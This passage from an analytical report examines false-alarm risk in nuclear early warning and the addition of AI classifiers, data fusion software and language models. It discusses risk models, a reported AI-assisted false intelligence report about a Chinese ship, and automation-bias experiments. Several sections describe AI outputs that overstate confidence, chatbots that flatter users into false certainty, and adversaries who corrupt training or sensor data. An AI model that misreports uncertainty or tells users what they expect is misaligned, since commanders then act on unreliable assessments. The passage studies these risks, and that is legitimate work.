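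Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) address this problem for the American command system in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*. They define probability as a degree of belief, so they can use Bayes' rule without a long record of past attacks, but they acknowledge that limited evidence may make the figures "fuzzy". They therefore treat uncertainty about the probabilities separately, and ask how much weight a prudent leader should give it when a mistake could mean an accidental nuclear attack.

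Labeling warnings "ambiguous" or "unambiguous" can hide the same uncertainty. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that this division gives policymakers a false sense of security. In the example, the same alarm would seem ambiguous on an ordinary day and nearly unambiguous in a crisis.

The likelihood ratio is easier to estimate than the base rate, at least for missiles, because warning crews can observe dozens of test launches a year. For underwater drones, even the likelihood ratio is hard to estimate, because recordings of Poseidon are rare and there is no public count of how often harmless objects sound like it.

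### Overlapping false alarms: models from the 1980s

Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war by breaking it into steps that are easier to study. Their models mostly estimate how often a false alarm would lead to a launch, not how often an alarm is real. The two are connected because if one country launched by mistake, an alarm in the country under attack would be real.

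The alarms of 1979 and 1980 prompted several early models. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by an American naval officer, compared two launch policies in peacetime. Marsh counted six threat assessment conferences over false alarms between 1977 and 1983, so presidents willing to launch on evidence from one type of sensor could have to decide whether to launch about once a year.

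The risk is much lower if the president waits for both infrared and radar alarms. Two false alarms would then have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allowed for carrying out a launch order. With a missile flight of 30 minutes, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. Marsh assumed that alarms occur at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). At one alarm a year, the chance that another begins within 27 minutes is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.005%. That works out to one overlap every 19,467 years on average. For missiles from nearby submarines, which leave less time for an overlap, the average is one every 58,400 years.

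These reassuring figures depend on the alarms being unrelated, but the two alarms of June 1980, three days apart, were related. Marsh's count also seems to include the conference of March 1980, when Soviet submarines really had launched missiles. Infrared satellites and radars can both detect a real launch, so requiring them to agree would not prevent people from misinterpreting it.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached a far more worrying result. They assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they estimated about a 50% chance that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur during a lengthy crisis.

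The two studies differ so much partly because they cover different conditions. Marsh modelled peacetime, when a second type of sensor would have to confirm the warning. Models like that of Wallace and colleagues focus on alarms that staff cannot resolve before leaders run out of time. These models are based on missile display conferences about possible threats, which NORAD held between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for treating these conferences as false alarms, because staff normally resolved them without needing a decision from higher authority.

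In such models, the share of alarms still unresolved when a decision is due depends heavily on the time available. Suppose staff take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, and the times follow an exponential distribution, in which long delays become steadily rarer. Only 0.3% of alarms would last longer than 20 minutes, roughly the decision time for a long-range missile, but about 40% would last longer than 3.25 minutes, a typical decision time for a missile from a nearby submarine. These times are central values from the inputs that Barrett and colleagues later used, drawing largely on Wallace and colleagues.

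### A fault tree for accidental war

Barrett and colleagues combined these ideas in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how smaller failures could lead to a disaster. The model multiplies probabilities where several failures must all occur, and adds rates where any one of several routes is enough. For a launch to happen in the model, a false alarm must occur, officers must promote it to a missile attack conference, and a leader must decide to fire. In a crisis, a display conference that staff fail to resolve in time can also reach the leader.

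For each input, the team chose a range of values instead of a single number. A computer then drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the risk each time. The main inputs show how thin the evidence is:

| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis each year | 0–6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
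| Display conferences a year | 43–255 | NORAD data, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences a year | 0 or 2 | NORAD data, 1977–83 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a convincing false alarm in calm times | 33% on average | One case, in 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | No cases |

The mean estimate was a 2% chance per year that either country would launch because of a false alarm. The median was 0.9%, and the 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7%. On the assumption that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

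Crises accounted for about half of the risk in the main version of the model. With average inputs, the United States and Russia would be in crisis for the equivalent of about 14 hours a year, so a day in a crisis would be several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

The model only loosely constrains the base rate in the invented example. If half of the mistaken launches were Russian, the 90% range would imply a daily chance of attack on the United States, from this cause alone, of between about 1 in 3.7 million and 1 in 10,000. The chance of attack after an alarm from sensor A could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 49%.

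Other researchers have estimated the risk of nuclear war from all causes. Hellman puts it on the order of 1% a year, using near misses as evidence about a disaster that has not yet happened. He draws an analogy with Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000, but whose tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners. More than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank, and the fatal accident began the same way. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, considered crises, false alarms and conventional wars, and estimated that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years had been greater than 50%. Spread evenly over that period, this is also at least 1% a year.

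### Are the numbers worth anything?

The obvious criticism is that the most important inputs are guesses. The fault tree's 33% chance of a launch in calm times comes from a standard formula that starts by treating every probability as equally likely, then adjusts for one case in which nobody fired, the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. Two such cases would have reduced the estimate to 25%, and eight would have reduced it to 10%.

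Estimates based on near misses have a similar problem. Hellman suggests there was about a 25% chance that a Soviet submarine would have fired a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, because one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to use it. Baum and colleagues cite another account in which the submarine was never close to firing. They compiled 60 historical incidents and 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start, but declined to calculate a total because this would require "considerable guesswork". Experts disagree about whether many of the incidents, or none, came close to nuclear war.

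The agreement between several estimates of around 1% a year is therefore only weak evidence that they are right. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's work, and everyone in the field draws on much the same Cold War incidents. The studies could agree because they share errors, as sensors that share a ground station can.

Barrett and colleagues accept much of the criticism. NORAD has not released false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so the alarm data they used were already about 30 years old. They think some inputs are probably too high, but the model also leaves out many ways the system could fail, which would make the total too low. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

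Supporters reply that a model can be useful even if its estimate of the overall risk is wrong. Hellman argues that finding and reducing weak points is at least as important as estimating that risk. An engineer could see that Concorde's tyres were a problem without knowing the exact probability of a crash. Analysts can also use models to compare safeguards, because each comparison uses the same guesses before and after the change, so some of the errors cancel out.

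Barrett and colleagues tested keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give leaders more time. The median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries did this, and to 0.5% if both instead kept their forces at lower alert half the time. The submarine measure also reduced the risk more when the team assumed that leaders would launch only in a crisis.

This reply is persuasive only for safeguards whose effect the model does not assume. The team assumed that a false alarm could not lead to a launch while a country's forces were at lower alert, so lowering alert half the time was bound to remove about half the risk. The result for moving submarines is more informative because it depends on how decision times compare with the time needed to resolve alarms, though those times are uncertain too.

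A ranking also covers only the dangers included in the model. The National Academies warn that analysts will underestimate the risk if they leave out types of scenario, and that they must account for links between scenarios. The fault tree has no branch for underwater drones. The closest branch is a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. In the median estimates, this was much less likely than an ordinary false alarm to produce a warning serious enough for a missile attack conference. But in a supplement, Barrett and colleagues call several of the inputs for this branch "somewhat arbitrary". They also assume that a terrorist attack and a crisis would coincide only by chance, whereas an anonymous nuclear explosion in a harbour would almost certainly cause a crisis.

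An underwater branch would also need different timings. The existing models assume that staff resolve alarms within minutes and that a missile's flight time sets the deadline for leaders to decide. Sweden took almost six months to identify one photographed work vessel. For a suspected drone, the average time needed to identify it and the average time left to decide are both unknown, so the models' central comparison between the two would have almost no data behind it.

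## Where is AI being added to nuclear warning, and how could it raise a false alarm?

Governments and defence companies hope that AI will help staff identify threats faster. Public documents describe a good deal of AI work around nuclear forces, but much less inside the warning systems. Rule-based programs, trained classifiers and language models make different mistakes, so each might cause a false alarm in a different way.

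### Three kinds of software

A rule-based program follows instructions written by engineers. It might report a missile launch if an infrared source stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds and moves like a rocket. The same input always produces the same output, so engineers can trace an error to a particular rule. Nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can predict and verify, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Rule-based programs are weak at handling events that the engineers did not foresee, such as the sunlight on clouds that a Soviet computer reported as missiles in 1983.

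A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Developers might give it thousands of recordings marked "tanker" or "whale", and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Many now use deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. Deep learning recognises complex patterns such as acoustic signatures much better than older methods, but developers can rarely point to a rule that explains a given answer.

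A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can summarise reports, answer questions and imitate a house style. It can also make false statements in fluent prose, because likely wording isn't necessarily accurate. Further training and access to databases reduce these errors but have not eliminated them.

### What each country has documented

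Saalman's (2026) survey for SIPRI, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found that the United States publishes the most about AI and its nuclear forces, with China a distant second. The clearest American example already in use is Pathfinder, which merges data for NORAD from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. These data were previously held in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner report that operators can now assess threats faster, but NORAD stopped publishing false alarm rates in the 1980s, so outsiders cannot check whether Pathfinder has also reduced errors.

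Companies describe machine learning that removes false tracks, which are apparent targets that are not real threats. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* describes a software update that helps the radar of Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, tell true threats from other tracks. AI reportedly cut the work behind the update from weeks to hours. Aegis is not a nuclear early warning system. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* is more relevant, claiming that AI processes satellite data in seconds and picks out changes that could indicate a threat. Both articles are promotional, so they are weak evidence of how well the products work.

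In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for software that merges live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Each alert should carry a confidence score and a record of the data behind it. The alerts could go to a human analyst or directly to other machines that automate parts of command and control.

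This was a request for proposals, due on 24 September, not a working system. DIU expects companies to demonstrate their software in an unclassified test environment. The request covers space and missiles but not the sea, and leaves open whether the software would feed the nuclear warning network. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes similar work in industry, including a partnership that Northrop Grumman and the AI company Camgian announced in July to bring AI into air and missile defence.

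Strategic Command has said it wants more AI. In March 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests adoption was still limited. He promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Language models may already be closer to nuclear work than official documents suggest. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. This does not show what the AI was doing, and helping to draft a maintenance plan would be very different from helping to judge a warning.

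China's documented work consists mainly of research and contracts. Saalman reports that CASIC, a state-owned missile manufacturer, began work as early as 2015 on deep learning for target recognition and on sensors that combine data from several radars. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI to predict the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which can manoeuvre on the way to their targets. One Chinese military contract was for an AI "early warning platform", but the platform was meant to detect cyberattacks.

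Whether AI helps run China's missile warning system is still a matter of speculation. Saalman infers that AI would help the missile forces sift large amounts of data as their sensor network grows. The question matters more if China is moving toward launch on warning.

India has published even less. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian diplomats have refused to discuss the subject with Saalman. The programmes India does describe are mostly for border surveillance and conventional warfare, and include underwater drones for surveillance, decoys and strikes. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less reason than the United States to automate its warning systems to make them faster.

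Saalman's survey does not cover Russia, and there is particularly little public evidence about AI in Russian warning systems. The Soviet Union used computers to classify satellite warnings and built Perimeter, a partly automated system for retaliation, but this is not evidence that Russia uses machine learning for warning today. Poseidon presumably needs autonomous navigation to cross an ocean, but navigation is a different task from judging whether an attack is under way.

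### The case for AI

Raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, whereas a better classifier can reduce both errors. In the earlier invented example, a threshold of 1 gave 159 false alarms per 1,000 harmless events and missed 16% of attacks. If AI found extra clues that raised the average attack score from 2 to 3, a threshold of 1.5 would give 67 false alarms per 1,000 and miss 7% of attacks. Staff who saw fewer false alarms might also take the remaining alarms more seriously.

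AI could also detect faulty equipment. Mishra and Reiner describe software that learns from past data which patterns come before a failure and alerts operators to unusual readings. Software that had learned what NORAD's normal messages looked like might have blocked the false missile counts of 1980. But a simple rule that compared outgoing messages with NORAD's own screen could have done the same without AI.

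AI could save more time than DIU's target of a few seconds suggests. In the earlier model of how quickly staff resolve alarms, about 40% of alarms were still unresolved when leaders would have to respond to a missile from a nearby submarine. If AI halved the average time staff needed, that share would fall to about 16%. Leaders would lose this benefit if the military used the faster warning to plan a faster launch.

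With an undersea contact, checking more possible explanations would matter more than speed. A system that automatically compared every sound with the positions of nearby boats might have suggested within minutes that the submarine Sweden thought it had detected in 1982 was a taxi boat.

Some Chinese researchers also expect AI to reduce the danger. Saalman cites a 2022 paper by an academic at Dalian Maritime University, who argues that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University says better reconnaissance could give states that distrust each other more credible information. But it also warns that AI could help the United States find mobile missile launchers, which would make China and Russia worry whether their second-strike forces would survive.

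These benefits are plausible, especially where developers have many labelled examples, as they do for merchant ships. But no public test shows that AI has reduced false alarms in a working nuclear warning system.

### Training without real attacks

A classifier for nuclear attacks has almost no real examples to learn from. Developers can use recordings of missile test launches, but a test usually involves one missile or a few, from a known site. They have at most a handful of secret recordings of nuclear underwater drones. They can supplement these recordings with simulations, and DIU's request favours companies that can use synthetic data to study current and future threats.

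A simulated attack reflects its designers' guesses about what a real one would look like. If they assume that a hostile drone would move slowly and quietly towards a naval base, a classifier trained on the simulations learns to associate slow, quiet vehicles near bases with an attack. A harmless survey drone may also fit that description. More simulations based on the same assumption would only strengthen the association.

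The same shortage limits testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system catches at least 99% of attacks, engineers would need to see it catch about 300 real attacks without a miss. To show with the same confidence that it gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, they would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could save time by testing it on old recordings from many places, but only if those recordings covered a wide range of conditions. Even then, the recordings could not include any new type of survey drone built after they were made.

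Engineers can retrain a classifier when conditions change, but each new version may make new mistakes. In its request, DIU also favours companies that can automate retraining and deployment. If new versions were deployed faster than they could be tested, operators could be relying on one that nobody had examined properly.

### One sonar contact, from hydrophone to report

Suppose that the unfamiliar vehicle in the earlier crisis example, which appears near a naval base just after a Russian submarine with nuclear drones has left port, is a research institute's new survey drone. The example is invented, but it uses only kinds of software that already exist or that a military has requested. The doubt about the contact shrinks at each stage:

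| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Hydrophones | A faint sound just above the detection threshold, moving at about 8 knots |
| Classifier | Hostile underwater drone, score 98% |
| Fusion software | One hostile track, three supporting sources, 50% chance of a weapon |
| Language model | A written report that a nuclear-capable drone is approaching the base |

**The classifier has no category for the new drone.** Its only categories are ship, whale and hostile drone, and it gives each one a raw score for how well the sound fits. Say the scores are 0 for ship, −1 for whale and 4 for hostile drone. A standard formula raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 1, 0.37 and 54.6. It then divides each of these by their total, about 56, to get a percentage. Hostile drone gets 98%.

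If the sound fit every category much worse, with raw scores of −10, −11 and −6, the hostile drone would still get 98%, because the formula uses only the differences between the scores. The percentage means only that the sound is more like a hostile drone than like a ship or a whale, even if it is not much like any of them.

**The score may be overconfident even for familiar sounds.** Training pushes a neural network's score for each correct label towards 100%. The scores on its training examples can keep rising after the network has stopped getting better at labelling new ones. Engineers can check calibration, or how closely the scores match how often the system is right, by collecting many sounds that scored about 98% and counting how many were labelled correctly. They can do this for ships and whales, but not for real attacks by nuclear drones, because there have been none.

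One of DIU's requirements could make this problem worse. DIU asks for "high-confidence notifications" about objects close together in "degraded data environments". When the data are poor, a well-calibrated system would often have to report low confidence. A company could therefore seem to meet the requirement by supplying software that reports more confidence than the data justify.

**The fusion software counts one mistake three times.** Its designers know that a score of 98% is not the true chance of an attack, so they treat each alert as multiplying the odds by ten. If about 1 in 1,000 unidentified contacts in a crisis like this one were a weapon, then by Bayes' rule one alert would raise the chance that a contact is a weapon from 0.1% to about 1%.

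The software then finds two more sources that seem to agree. A second group of hydrophones has picked up the same drone, but its recordings go to the same classifier, which makes the same mistake. An intelligence summary also mentions a suspected drone, but its author was relying on the first alert. The software treats all three sources as independent and multiplies the odds by 1,000, which gives a 50% chance of a weapon, when the evidence still justifies only about 1%.

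Merging all the data into one picture can also make a fault harder to notice. In June 1980, officers doubted the attack was real partly because each command post was receiving different numbers. If every post had relied on the same merged display, a fault in its software could have shown them all the same false attack.

**The language model's summary leaves out the remaining doubt.** A duty officer uses the model to summarise the contact for senior commanders. The summary describes a nuclear-capable drone, probably released by the Russian submarine, approaching the base. No sensor has tracked the drone from the submarine or measured its payload. The model has linked the two events because they make a coherent story, and its summary presents a 50% estimate as fact.

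How the officer phrases the question may also affect the answer. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper from February, which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gave people a false sense of confidence. If the officer asked whether the contact could be a Russian nuclear drone, the answer might lean towards yes.

The senior commanders now have a clear report and no sign that anything is wrong with it. They could discover how uncertain the detection was by checking the original recording, in which the sound is barely detectable and does not match any known weapon. Whether they would check depends on how much they trust the software and how much time they think they have.

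An opponent could make any of these errors more likely by sending misleading signals to the sensors or corrupting the data that the software uses. Few states would want to convince an enemy that it was under nuclear attack, but deception meant for another purpose could have that effect. For example, a navy might release decoys to hide its missile submarines, and the other side's classifier might mistake the decoys for weapons. The Tsinghua report suggests using deception to protect retaliatory forces, but acknowledges that such measures could lead to misjudgement and accidental escalation.

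Accidents can also corrupt data, as in 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on live screens. If simulated data entered a classifier's training set with the wrong label, the mistake could affect many later alerts and would be harder to find than a faulty chip.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an AI-assisted intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The error was much like the one in the sonar example. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

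The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and the analyst gave this intelligence to a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

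The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board before officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

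CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products. Without knowing which model the analyst used, outsiders cannot tell whether a better one would have avoided the mistake.

The evidence comes from four anonymous people who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Other outlets repeated CNN's account, so their stories do not confirm it independently. The remark about nearly starting a war is one person's opinion. Boarding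 the ship could have caused a serious confrontation with China, but both governments would have had chances to stop it from becoming a war.

This was a failure of intelligence, not of early warning. In the published accounts, no satellite or radar reported an attack, and nobody considered launching a nuclear weapon. The chatbot was wrong about a ship's cargo, but even a real shipment of parts for a weapons programme would not have been an attack on the United States.

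The case shows how an AI error can lead to a military operation when the error looks like ordinary intelligence. Schuler points out that the flawed analysis apparently looked like a conventional report because of its familiar format. People caught the mistake, which counts in favour of human checks, but only very late. The published accounts do not explain why officials looked again, so it is unclear whether a rule required the check or someone happened to have doubts.

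CNN also found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Different organisations used different systems and safety procedures. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pushing them to adopt AI quickly. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy for an "AI-first" military, with AI supporting decisions from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks.

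One incident cannot show that AI makes more mistakes than people do. In 1964, NSA staff working without AI produced a faulty translation that officials took as proof of an attack. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports the American military produces or how many are wrong, so outsiders cannot compare their error rate with that of reports produced without AI.

But a false report like this could enter a warning system. The software that DIU wants would take in classified intelligence reports alongside radar and satellite data. If the system gave intelligence as much weight as sensor data, as Blair says NORAD once did, an invented finding could appear to confirm a false alarm. DIU's requirement to record where data came from would help only if the report's author had noted that the finding came from a chatbot.

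## Would human operators catch the machine's mistake?

People dismissed every known false missile alarm in time and called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. The retired American general Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that governments increasingly agree that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) suspects that those who want a human "in the loop" are picturing someone like Petrov. But an operator's ability to catch a mistake depends on working conditions as well as the person.

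### What an operator needs

To overrule a warning, an operator needs time to examine it, information from a source other than the machine, the authority to act on doubts, and training that includes false alarms.

The officers who rejected the false missile counts of 1979 and 1980 had independent sensor data to check them against. Limited authority was a bigger problem, since the alert of 3 June 1980 continued long after NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected anything. An operator may also be reluctant to use the authority they have, because they would probably take all the blame for dismissing a real attack but would only be following the machine if they passed on a false alarm.

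If every training exercise ends in an attack, operators learn that an alarm means an attack. Outside exercises, almost all alarms are false, so realistic exercises would include many false alarms and some equipment faults.

Lack of time harms leaders' judgement as well as operators'. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first few days, and the government had time to drop them. Manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons could leave leaders with only a few minutes to decide.

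### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may follow wrong advice (an error of commission), which in a warning post could turn a false alarm into a reported attack. They may also fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission), which could let a real attack go unreported. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement.

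During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a complicated series of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and units were used to relying on the automatic settings. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

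In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling crews to trust their software less, which might have saved the Tornado, would therefore not have saved the airliner.

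Like nuclear warning crews, these crews had to judge a computer's classification quickly and in fear of attack. But they also controlled the weapons, which nuclear warning crews do not.

### Testing people with pictures of aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

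Each participant had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most test rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

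Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their background in AI made a modest difference. With other factors held constant, people with the least background switched 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate how well they understand it. Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

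But switching is not always a sign of bias. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

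| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, because participants who had already chosen the wrong answer could not be misled. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as they were during practice, wrong advice changed about a tenth of the cadets' correct answers and a third of the public's.

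Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants in both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. But their figures of about 45% for rejecting correct advice probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. Only about half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that participants failed to switch about nine times out of ten when the AI was right. Many of those who didn't switch had presumably answered correctly the first time and had no reason to.

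Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time compared with 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description had no connection with whether the advice was right in this experiment, even though trusting a tested system more is normally sensible. Such a description might also mislead a nuclear warning crew, because nobody can test a classifier on real nuclear attacks.

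The experiment is only a rough guide to how crews at a warning post would behave. Participants worked alone for a few seconds at a time, with nothing at stake, while warning crews have minutes, colleagues and a checklist. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas a good warning system might go years without a serious error, which could make crews too trusting. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a warning system could therefore make its crew less likely to notice the remaining errors.

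### Do trained crews do better?

One reason to trust trained crews is that the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Nuclear warning crews have much more relevant practice than cadets. In 1979 and early 1980, NORAD's staff held about seven routine display conferences a day, nearly all of them about signals that proved harmless. Crews also work in teams and follow set procedures, so one person's mistake need not decide the outcome.

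But the evidence that West Point's training caused the cadets' better results is weak, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it did. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public sample dates from 2022, when fewer people had used AI. The researchers describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is even less evidence about serving officers, let alone nuclear warning crews or sonar operators.

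Strict procedures can also cause the problem they are meant to prevent. The Patriot crews were trained soldiers, and relying on the automatic settings was established practice. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures that required staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy justified could have equally bad results, even if no individual operator were biased. Training and procedures probably help when they require crews to check the machine and give them something to check it against.

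### Is a human in the loop enough?

Even an alert operator can be misled by bad information. Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, worried that keeping a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other new technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. Their concern led Shaw, Williams and colleagues to interview 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025). The report covers a range of opinions and does not claim a consensus, so it is evidence that experts take the worry seriously, but it does not measure how often human control would fail.

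Shaw and colleagues identify two ways human operators could become a weak point. People who use AI too much may lose the skill to do the work themselves, making them less able to spot the AI's mistakes. An adversary could also use commercial data to identify people with nuclear responsibilities, then deceive or harass them through their personal phones and email accounts. For example, a sonar operator might receive a false rumour of an approaching drone just before an ambiguous contact appeared. However, the interviews also suggested that new technology could give leaders more confidence in genuine warnings.

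Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that people can make poor decisions even with accurate information. They emphasise "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. People also have limited attention, so an immediate goal such as protecting troops can distract them from the long-term consequences of a nuclear war. AI adds to the strain because warnings, images and reports can arrive faster than anyone can absorb them.

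Slovic and Lin support the argument about numbing with survey experiments on nearly 3,000 Americans, also reported in the journal article *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). In one experiment, participants considered an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and prevent any more American troop deaths. The strike was preferred to continuing the ground war by 31.6% of participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

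The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but the share choosing either strike rose to 40%, because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. This suggests that the options leaders see can influence their decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* similarly warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions.

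The experiment is only indirect evidence about false alarms. Participants decided whether to use nuclear weapons in a war that had already started, and did not have to judge whether a warning was real. They also had a few clear facts to consider, so the experiment did not test the plausible claim that AI will overwhelm leaders with information.

Operators might find a well-written AI report hard to question because of the "illusion of validity", which McDermott (2026) discusses. This is unjustified confidence in a judgement, often because the evidence seems to fit together, as it did in the language model's summary in the earlier sonar example. Emotion may also discourage careful checking. In research published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 89% of a military sample expected to feel high levels of anger if they were the target of a significant military escalation, while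 only 29% expected high levels of fear. Angry people are more likely to consider riskier options.

AI Frontiers is more optimistic about leaders, arguing that politicians trust their own judgement too much to blindly follow an AI's advice on nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable argument that a president wouldn't launch because a chatbot recommended it. But the same president might still believe an AI's account of what the sonar had detected, especially if an officer presented it as an ordinary intelligence assessment.

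### What could a sonar operator check?

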